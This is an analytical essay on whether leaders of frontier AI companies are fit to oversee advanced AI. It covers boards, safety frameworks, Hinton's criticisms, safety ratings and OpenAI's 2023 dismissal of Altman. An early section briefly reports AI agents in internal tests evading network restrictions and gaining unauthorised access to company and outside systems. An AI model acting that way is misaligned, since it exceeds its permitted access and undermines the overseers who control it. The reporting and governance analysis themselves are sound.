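# Are the leaders of large technology firms fit to oversee advanced AI, and what can governance do about it?

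## Who decides about frontier AI, and what fitness to decide means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Very few organisations do this work. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of databases on the industry, credits the world's most powerful systems to a handful of companies and research labs. The reason is largely cost. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to the immense resources that a training run takes, a training run being the long computation in which a model learns from data. (That Altman is Dan Altman, a researcher at Google DeepMind.)

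A few chief executives and founders decide how fast to build advanced AI, when to release it, and which risks to accept, and their decisions affect everyone else. Some people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, doubt that these leaders should hold such power. Others reply that nobody knows the technology better, or that the alternatives are worse. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as who can overrule whom, and partly due to people using the word "fit" in several senses at once.

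### The companies and the people who run them

In late 2026 five American companies are at or near the frontier. Dario Amodei leads Anthropic and Sam Altman leads OpenAI. In September their best systems were tied for first place on the main index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models. Mark Zuckerberg leads Meta, and Elon Musk leads SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. According to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), Meta and SpaceX had long been stuck in the second tier until their August releases closed much of the gap.

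Google DeepMind, the AI unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, changed its leader that same month. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, but *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he is a senior vice president who answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Pichai therefore has the final say over the Google models that Kavukcuoglu's unit builds.

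Companies outside the United States matter too, because they aren't bound by what American firms decide for themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices, includes DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai from China and Mistral from France. None of those four has published its own safety rules.

### What they decide

The first decision is whether to start a training run, which commits a great deal of money and produces a system whose abilities nobody knows exactly beforehand. A later decision is whether to release the model to customers, to which ones, and with what safeguards. Most of the industry's safety rules apply at this point. Goemans and colleagues argue that the release decision settles less than it used to, because users can raise a model's abilities afterwards. They can give it more computing time per question,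 build software around it, or connect it to data that the developer never had. A company may therefore judge in good faith that a model is safe and still be wrong about what users can later make it do.

Leaders also decide how far AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, may act without a person watching. Much of this happens inside the company before any release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, agents in internal training and security tests at OpenAI got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. No person directed the agents' individual steps, but people had chosen how closely to watch them.

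Companies also decide whether to tell anyone about an incident like that. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Outsiders know about these cases because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found. New laws require companies to report some incidents, but the company is still the first to learn of an incident and to judge how serious it was.

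The power to change the company's own safety rules is arguably the most important of the five, since whoever holds it can loosen the limits on the other four. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold.

### Boards, public benefit corporations and safety frameworks

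Formally, a chief executive is an employee. The shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive, sets the pay, approves the largest commitments and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors meet a few times a year, work mostly from what management tells them, and leave the running of the company to management. A founder whose shares carry extra votes can pick the directors who are supposed to supervise the founder.

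American company law gives directors two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and think before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. They owe both duties to the company and its shareholders, but not to a stranger whom a reckless AI release would injure, though that person can sue over the injury afterwards. Directors must obey the law, and they may consider other people's interests where that serves the company in the long run. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly and on adequate information.

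A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors must consider. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires directors to balance that purpose, shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each, and only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the public, can sue over how directors balance them. In practice, this legal structure protects directors who want to give up profit for safety much more than it compels those who don't.

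Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August, gave a related reason for leaving to found a public benefit corporation. According to Nolan, he told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company leaves room for choices that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Dean's emphasis on being outside the stock market raises a concern about Anthropic, which is also a public benefit corporation but is preparing to list its shares.

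A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, is a typical example. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its recommendations. In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

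Much depends on what "sufficiently" means for a given model, and the table shows who decides that at each company. The last two columns follow the Future of Life Institute's reading of the companies' own frameworks, with evidence up to early June 2026.

| Company | Leader | Who approves a release | Who above them can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The chief executive and a designated risk executive | The board and a separate trust receive the decision; they must approve it only where the case for going ahead leans heavily on rivals posing the greater risk |
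| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Company leadership, which can overrule its safety advisers | A board committee can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, under Sundar Pichai | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | No board committee named |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The chief AI officer | The board oversees compliance; its power over releases is unspecified |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | Nobody named | Nobody named |

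The institute is an advocacy group as well as a grader, and it gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so its letter grades partly reflect its own views. The table's entries depend much less on those views, because anyone can check them against the frameworks. An earlier comparison of twelve developers, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), had similar results. It found that only three had a board-level risk committee, and that at most of the others the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. A framework can leave out a control that exists in practice, but outsiders can't rely on one they haven't been told about.

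### Four meanings of fitness

Fitness to oversee advanced AI covers four things that people often conflate. A leader is competent if they understand the technology and can run the organisation that makes it. They are honest if they tell the board, the government and the public what they believe and know. Their incentives are sound if they do not stand to gain from taking risks that fall on others. They are answerable if somebody else can demand an explanation and act if it is bad.

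Competence and honesty are qualities of the person, but incentives depend mostly on the person's situation, and answerability depends almost entirely on what other people are able to do. Even accurate testimony about a leader's brilliance or good character therefore doesn't cover incentives or answerability.

Suppose a chief executive understands her company's systems as well as anyone, and truthfully says that the next model needs another six months of testing. Her rivals will not wait. If she delays alone, another company will release an equally dangerous system at about the same time she had planned to, and her company will lose customers, staff and influence over how the industry behaves. So she releases on time. Her board is content, and nobody outside the company has the power to stop her. She was competent and honest, but her incentives pushed her into a risk she thought unwise, and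 no one could hold her to her own judgement.

This is close to what the leaders of the real companies say about themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its most capable systems more slowly, and that Altman and Musk agreed. They add that a company that paused alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Financial commitments also make it harder to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic had signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, many of them running years ahead. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. He may well mean it, but OpenAI's position may not allow him to act on it.

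There is also reason to be suspicious when a leader says "We would stop if the others did", because the promise requires nothing as long as the others keep going. The Future of Life Institute observed in July that every company's support for a pause depended on rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. The proposals also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would judge. A leader who sincerely wanted a way out of the race would presumably work on those details, so progress on them is some evidence of sincerity.

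### Acting for others while knowing more than they do

Economists call the underlying difficulty here a principal–agent problem. One party (the agent) acts for another (the principal), knows things the principal cannot easily check, and wants something at least slightly different. When a driver takes her car to a garage, for example, the mechanic is her agent. He knows more about the fault than she does and earns more from a bigger repair. The usual remedies are to pay him in a way that ties his gain to hers, to inspect the work, or to keep the right to take the car elsewhere.

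In frontier AI, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, these relations are nested. Society relies on governments, governments rely on the companies, boards rely on executives, and users rely on developers. At each link, the party that decides may know more than the party that depends on it, and may have stronger reasons to go ahead than to wait. A remedy for one link can make another worse. For example, paying executives in shares aligns their interests with those of shareholders. But if investors reward speed, the same shares set executives' interests against those of the people who would bear the consequences of an accident and who never agreed to the arrangement.

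Nobody wants a catastrophe, chief executives included, which narrows the gap between their interests and the public's but doesn't close it. Someone who stands to gain a fortune or a place in history may accept a risk of disaster that a person with little to gain would refuse. They may also sincerely believe the risk is lower than it is, and outsiders who lack the company's data will struggle to dispute that.

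### Institutional control and the four questions

If good character cannot settle the matter, we need to examine who else has power over the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate two kinds of control. Technical control is the practical ability to monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control requires identifiable people with "the information, authority, independence and time required to decide" on using those technical means. A working off switch gives little protection if the only person allowed to press it learns of the trouble too late or would lose their job for pressing it. Authority to stop a system is likewise useless without the technical means to do so.

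The definition is demanding because it excludes the power to warn, audit or recommend, and requires that people answer for failing to act. Three of the paper's authors work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper proposes, which is a reason to treat its remedies with caution. The definition draws on older ideas about public accountability and does not depend on those remedies.

Four questions turn it into something one can put to any company, law or proposed institution.

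1. Who can remove the leader? The answer may be a superior, a board or a majority of votes. It matters whether they could do it in practice, and whether the leader chose them.

2. Who can stop a decision? This is stop authority: the power to halt a training run, a release or a running system. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks it, because the company's leaders can reject its advice. The board committee above them has it on paper. Rosenbacke and colleagues would want to see it used, or at least tested under independent observation, before counting on it.

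3. Who outside the company sees enough to judge? Access is part of this and independence is the other part. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning: the regulator left Boeing to check its own aeroplane, and 346 people died in two crashes.

4. What happens if they are ignored? Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, had voiced concerns for years and had used many of those powers. It never used the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

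## Geoffrey Hinton's doubts about the leaders, and the replies

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, is probably the best-known critic of the people who run AI companies. He spent about fifty years on neural networks, an approach most of his field thought hopeless. These programs learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. In 2012 he and two graduate students built one that recognised objects in photographs well, and today's chatbots descend from that work. Google bought their company the next year and employed Hinton for a decade. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics.

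Hinton left Google in May 2023. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he told the *New York Times* he regretted his life's work, because it was hard to see how to stop bad actors from misusing it. In *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'* (Kumar, 2025), he says he left because he was 75 and could no longer program effectively, and that leaving also let him talk about the risks more freely. He calls it a myth that he resigned in order to tell the truth, as many people believed. Google had asked him to stay and work on safety.

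Hinton thinks Google behaved fairly responsibly while he worked there, and he isn't a whistleblower. He judges the leaders' characters by their public conduct and, in a few cases, from knowing them personally. His claims about incentives don't depend on his personal judgement in the same way, because other people can check them.

### What Hinton has said

Hinton made both kinds of criticism in a June 2025 interview on Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary Of A CEO*, which The Singju Post transcribed. He said that the law requires big companies to try to maximise profit, and that this is not what anyone should want from AI developers. He also said that Musk has no moral compass, unlike Ilya Sutskever, a former student of his who had left OpenAI, though he credited Musk with electric cars and with keeping Ukraine's communications running. He declined to judge Sam Altman, whom he doesn't know,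 but said that Altman used to say AI would probably kill everyone and now said there was little to worry about. He suspected that the reason for the change was money, then revised this to a mixture of money and power.

Hinton's most widely repeated remark came a month later, as an aside in a conversation about jobs and inequality on the One Decision podcast episode *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). One of the hosts, Richard Dearlove, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, suggested that mass unemployment would push countries towards autocracy. Hinton said he hadn't considered that argument before, but that AI did seem to be going that way. He called Musk and Zuckerberg oligarchs, asked whether his hosts trusted them, and said that his use of the word "oligarchs" had already given his own answer. Kumar reports that, in the same episode, Hinton said many people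 in big companies play down the risk in public. He named Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, as someone who understands the risks and wants to do something about them.

In August 2025, Hinton discussed company owners and researchers as groups, without singling out individuals. He told Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, that the owners want short-term profits and researchers want to solve whatever problem interests them. In his view, neither group starts by asking what will happen to humanity.

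In two interviews late that year, Hinton blamed both individual leaders and the wider system. NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025) reports that he told Bloomberg TV that AI would make Musk richer and put many people out of work, and that Musk wouldn't care. He added that he was using Musk as "a sort of stand-in" and that the fault lay in how we organise society. In December he was less forgiving. *Godfather of AI Criticizes Elon Musk for Irresponsible Behaviour in AI Sector* (Sun, 2025) quotes him calling Musk and Zuckerberg "just irresponsible". He said the other leaders know about the risks and would like to reduce them, but are in a very difficult situation because President Trump penalises companies that don't do what he wants.

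By 2026 Hinton was talking mostly about the situation the companies are in. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on corporate responsibility* quotes him from the Big Technology podcast, where he said that the companies have a duty, "as I understand it", to maximise profits for shareholders, but no comparable duty not to wipe out human beings. He said it is therefore not good that they are in charge of our future. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, an essay on the same interview, quotes his view that Anthropic is "caught in a bind" because it has to raise money to keep up with its rivals, which makes its original purpose hard to maintain.

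### Character and incentives

Two arguments run together in these interviews. One is about character:

1. The head of a frontier AI company has wide discretion over risks that fall on everybody.
2. Only someone who is responsible, and honest about those risks, should have such discretion.
3. Musk and Zuckerberg are irresponsible, and many other executives admit to less risk in public than they believe in.
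4. So these people should not have it.

The other is about incentives:

1. Whoever heads a frontier AI company needs investors' money, has rivals who won't wait, and deals with a government that can punish the company.
2. These pressures reward speed, and a leader who resists them stands to lose money, influence or the job.
3. Most people in that position, good or bad, will therefore take risks they would refuse if they were free to choose.
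4. Where a mistake may be irreversible, nobody under such pressure should have the last word.
5. So nobody who holds the job should have the last word on these risks.

The character argument and the incentive argument are independent. If Zuckerberg resigned and a person of perfect integrity took over Meta, the character argument would no longer apply to the company, but the incentive argument would. A reckless leader who wanted a place in history would still be dangerous even if a law removed every commercial and political reward for haste, and with them the basis for the incentive argument.

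The weak point of the character argument is its third premise. Altman's change of tone might be dishonest, or he might have changed his mind, and we can't tell which without knowing his private beliefs. Bartlett offered Hinton some evidence of this kind, a friend's report that the unnamed head of a leading AI company privately doesn't care what harm AI will do. But this story is anonymous and second-hand, so it shouldn't count for much.

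The incentive argument also has a weak point, at least as Hinton states it. The law does not require directors to maximize profit, least of all at a public benefit corporation such as OpenAI or Anthropic. But the argument does not depend on the legal claim. Anthropic is under financial pressure because it has to pay for computing power, and that pressure would be just as strong if shareholders had no rights.

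Hinton's memories of Google are better evidence than his point about the law. He told his December interviewer that Google had large chatbots working before anyone else and did not release them, partly because it worried about interfering with Google Search. He offers this as an example of responsibility, but the caution also protected the company's main product. Google released its own chatbot within months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The same people were running Google before and after, but waiting had become riskier for the company.

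### Different faults, different remedies

If the problem is the leaders' character, governance has to replace them, or at least give someone the power to do so. This requires boards that can dismiss a chief executive, checks on who may hold the post, and protection for employees who report a lie. If the problem is incentives, any replacements will soon face the same pressures, so governance has to change what the job rewards. The rules also have to bind all competitors at once, because a rule for one company mostly helps the others.

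Nearly all of Hinton's proposals belong to the second group. He told Bartlett that regulation should let companies pursue profit but make them do socially useful things to get it. He said Google Search needed no such rules because the company made money by giving people information, but YouTube does need them because it makes money by showing people more and more extreme videos. He also wants governments to force AI companies to put their resources into safety research, which they neglect because it isn't profitable. He answers the complaint that regulation is a brake on progress by saying that it is the steering wheel. In October 2026 he signed a scientists' letter asking for an international body on AI containment. He does not ask for Musk's or Zuckerberg's removal in any of these proposals.

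In June 2025, Hinton did not expect AI development to slow down, because companies and countries were competing and China would not slow down if the United States did. In September 2026, after Amodei had called for a slower pace, Hinton described the call as sensible. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports him saying that it would be foolish to build systems cleverer than people before anyone knows how to control them. The two views are compatible, since the earlier one was a forecast and the later one is advice.

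A more awkward problem with these remedies, which Hinton partly acknowledges, is that someone has to write the rules, and he has little confidence in the people who would do it. He told Bartlett about a US education secretary who kept calling the technology "A1", and he worried about politicians whom the companies own. On CNN, according to The Daily Beast, he said that the technology lobby would rather have no regulation and seemed to have "got to Trump". He told Bartlett that we really need a working world government run by thoughtful people, and that we don't have one. On One Decision, he hoped that the people with the most resources would build benevolent AI powerful enough to control the malicious kind, though many of those people are currently the ones he distrusts.

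### What the safety ratings show

If a leader's character strongly affects how a company behaves, companies run by people Hinton calls irresponsible should do worse than the rest, and Google DeepMind under Hassabis should do noticeably better. Two sets of ratings allow a rough check.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the non-profit SaferAI published in December 2025, scores what twelve companies have promised in writing. Its researchers gave each framework a percentage on each of 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

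The median score for risk governance was 20%. This category covers who decides, who may challenge the decision, and what auditors and the board do. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, a wider gap than in any other part of the study. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. Three other companies mentioned a similar role, and the remaining eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored nothing for it. Seven of the twelve scored nothing on internal audit. On these points, Hassabis's Google DeepMind looked no better on paper than Musk's xAI.

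The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 covers conduct as well as promises. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public sources and from a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in six areas, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. The governance grade depends on whether a company's legal structure enforceably puts safety ahead of profit and whether employees can safely report dangers. The table shows the grades of the five American companies beside Hinton's remarks. The overall scores use a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

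| Company | Leader in June 2026 | Hinton's view | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | His call to slow down is sensible; the company is in a bind | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Money and power seem to shape what he says | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Understands the risks and wants to act | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
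| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | An oligarch, irresponsible | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Elon Musk | An oligarch, irresponsible, no moral compass | F | D | F (0.65) |

The index's ratings support Hinton's doubts about the two men he singles out, who run the two worst-rated companies of the five. The index reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It also reports that Meta has undermined its own whistleblowing policy by the way it enforced a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company.

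The match deserves only limited weight. The institute also organised the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Hinton signed, so its outlook is close to his. xAI didn't answer the questionnaire this time, and a company that tells outsiders little is likely to get low marks whatever it does in private. Mistral and DeepSeek scored even lower than xAI, and Hinton's complaints don't include their leaders. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with the same two men in charge, and half a year is too short for their characters to have changed that much. Meta improved partly by publishing a fuller safety framework as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, which fits the incentive argument.

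The retreat from pause pledges supports the incentive argument more directly because it happened at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose leaders Hinton views very differently. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the graders, complains that companies used to promise to release new systems only with adequate safety measures and now plan to release them even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

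### The exception for Hassabis

Google DeepMind's record does not refute Hinton's good opinion of Hassabis, but gives it little support. The company answered the institute's questionnaire and extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. Hassabis said he would support a pause, which fits Hinton's description of him.

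However, Google DeepMind got the same B- as OpenAI on transparency and did slightly worse on governance. The index recommends that the company settle who has the authority to decide, appoint an executive risk officer and submit to an independent audit. It also lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as companies whose commercial conduct and stance on legislation don't match their leaders' reassuring words. Hinton had distinguished Hassabis from executives he criticized for playing down the risk in public.

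Hassabis may have been as concerned as Hinton believes and had little say over the parent company's lobbying and sales. Hinton would then be right about Hassabis's character, but the case would also show that good character can do little inside a large firm. Either way, any protection his good intentions gave the public now depends on how much influence he keeps as chair.

### Jensen Huang's attack

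Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier AI, criticized Hinton on a *New York Times* podcast in September 2026. According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), he said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity was not grounded in science.

Some of Hinton's predictions have been wrong, but the charge that all of them have is plainly false. In 2016 he said that we should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, and hospitals are still hiring radiologists. He was right about neural networks, on which he bet his career when almost nobody else would. He has also underestimated AI, and told One Decision that he had thought its dangers were far off and should have seen them sooner.

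Huang has a point about the number, because Hinton's estimates have varied too much to count as measurements. Hinton told Bartlett that his 10% to 20% was "just gut". In September 2026 he would say only that the honest figure was well above 1% and well below 99%. A month later, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted him as putting it at 1%.

Hinton replied in the *Guardian* on 13 October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. If someone told you that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, you wouldn't get on. The argument also works for much lower figures, as few people would board at 1%. But it leaves out the benefits of the journey. Hinton himself expects AI to do wonderful things for medicine and education, and a seriously ill person might accept a risky ride to hospital. Bus passengers can weigh the risks and benefits for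 themselves, though, while a few executives are making the decision about AI for everyone, including people who would refuse the risk.

Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips, though this doesn't make him wrong. He also said in the same interview that an AI lab that lacks control of its systems should not ship them. Hinton would agree, but the two disagree about how likely control is to fail and, by implication, about who should judge whether a lab has control.

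### The case for leaving decisions with the companies

The companies understand their systems better than anyone else. They know how they trained each model, they see its failures first, and they can change it in days, while a legislature may take years to define the terms. A regulator who knows less may forbid something harmless and miss something dangerous. Hinton's story about the education secretary supports this argument.

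That advantage is greater on some questions than on others. Hinton says that developers write the code that determines how a network learns, but that the network learns the rest from data, so their control over it resembles a parent's control over a child. Builders therefore know a great deal about making models more capable but much less about whether a far cleverer model would stay under control, which matters most in deciding whether to stop. Knowing more also doesn't settle how much risk other people should bear, just as a surgeon who knows more than a patient still needs the patient's consent.

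The companies' defenders also argue that if the careful firms stop, less careful ones will lead, and the ratings strengthen their argument. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all stopped in July 2026, the best-rated developer still at work would have been Meta, with a D+. The public would have faced much the same technology from companies with weaker safeguards, and the people most worried about safety would have lost their influence over it. Anthropic makes a version of this argument about China, and Hinton accepted much of the premise when he said that China wouldn't slow down.

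Hinton still rejects the conclusion. In an interview with Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he was glad that Anthropic at least warns of the dangers, but he described a choice between joining the more careful company in the hope that it develops advanced AI first and trying to slow everyone down. Kennedy places him firmly in the second camp. The risk that less careful rivals will pull ahead is a strong argument against one company stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a rule that binds them all, provided the rule also covers rivals abroad. Any company can also think of itself as the careful one. Researchers who worried about safety at OpenAI left to found Anthropic, which became another competitor at the frontier.

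Another reply is that the alternatives are worse, and Hinton's own testimony supports it. He says that the president punishes companies that don't do what he wants. Anyone who believes that should hesitate before giving the government more power over AI, since an official who can stop a dangerous model can also stop a company that has displeased the White House. This doesn't defeat the case for regulation, but the government's power needs limits and courts to enforce them. Relying on voluntary promises has risks too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

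The last reply disputes the incentive argument itself, because some founders can resist their investors. A founder who controls the votes can turn down a profitable release or spend heavily on safety, and shareholders can do little to stop it. Leaders can sometimes resist a government too. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. If enough leaders act this way, Hinton's claim that most people in the job will yield to pressure is too pessimistic.

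Controlling the votes doesn't slow a founder's rivals, however, and it frees the founder from people who might restrain them as well as from those who might hurry them. The founder's character also matters more, because nobody else can overrule them. Of the leaders Hinton has criticised, Zuckerberg and Musk have the most control over their companies.

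## OpenAI in 2023: the board that dismissed its chief executive

Sam Altman had no such control over OpenAI in 2023. He had no bloc of votes, and a majority of the board, which had no duty to investors, could dismiss him at any time. It did so on 17 November. Five days later he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. This is the best-documented attempt to remove the head of a frontier AI company, because most of the people involved later testified under oath in a lawsuit.

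### A board that answered to no investor

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Donations couldn't pay for the computing power this took, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit that could offer investors a limited share of any profits. Microsoft became the largest investor. According to *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023), Microsoft had invested $13 billion by the time of the dismissal but had no director of its own on the board.

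The nonprofit's directors controlled all of OpenAI. Fortune (2023) quotes the company's charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Directors normally owe fiduciary duties, such as loyalty, to a company and its shareholders, who can vote them out if they seem to be failing, but humanity had no such vote at OpenAI. State officials who supervise charities could in principle have intervened, but from day to day the directors answered only to one another.

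Half of the board's members were outsiders, and OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced the dismissal that they held no shares. This is close to the arrangement the incentive argument supports, since people who gained nothing from haste could make the final decision. Altman himself had praised it earlier in 2023, telling Bloomberg, "The board can fire me; I think that's important" (quoted in Analytics India Magazine). When an interviewer in Davos reminded him of the remark in January 2024, he replied, "The board did that," according to Fortune (2024).

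Three directors had left during 2023, which reduced the board from nine members to six. The insiders were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security. The bylaws let any four directors remove the other two without warning or a formal meeting.

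### Five days in November

At about noon on Friday 17 November, the directors dismissed Altman on a video call, and they announced it within the hour. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did. The board's statement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the board to do its job, but it gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He and three senior researchers resigned within hours.

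According to Altman, in PC Gamer's *Triumphant OpenAI CEO spends a whole interview dodging questions*, some directors phoned him on Saturday morning to ask whether he would discuss coming back. Investors were already pressing for his return. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without him, which would be contrary to its mission. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalls Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The directors also talked to Anthropic that weekend about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors liked it much more than he did. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

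On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate. Murati was now trying to get them reinstated, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Altman later told Bloomberg that this made him angrier than anything else that week. He had believed the directors wanted him back, and Quartz quotes him calling the appointment "real deception". But Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a summary of the leadership changes.

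Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research team at the company. On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed it and apologised publicly.

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman had his job back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman did not initially regain their seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that jurors later saw texts in which Altman and Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's largest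 investor, discussed new directors for the board that would supervise Altman.

### What came out later

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

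That last finding is weaker than it seems, because very little that a chief executive does, short of a crime, *obliges* a board to dismiss him. The directors had to judge whether they could still supervise Altman, and the summary leaves that question open. OpenAI has not published a full report, and the committee that received the findings included Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. On the day the summary came out, the board gave Altman back his seat and added three new directors. It also created an anonymous hotline for employees with complaints.

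Toner gave her side on a podcast that May. In the extract in *Helen Toner, ex-OpenAI board member*, she said that Altman had obstructed the board for years by withholding information, misrepresenting events and sometimes "outright lying". She said that the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. She also said that on several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

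Altman's failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it sounds. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, and hardly anyone there expected it to become famous, so he may simply not have thought it worth mentioning. The episode is better evidence of a limit on the board's authority to stop releases, because a board can't halt a release it doesn't know about.

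Toner's complaint about safety processes is compatible with WilmerHale's finding that safety did not drive the decision. The directors depended on Altman to tell them whether a product was dangerous and had stopped believing him, which was a problem even if they didn't think any particular product was dangerous.

In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the three outside directors asked for evidence, he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he heard of them.

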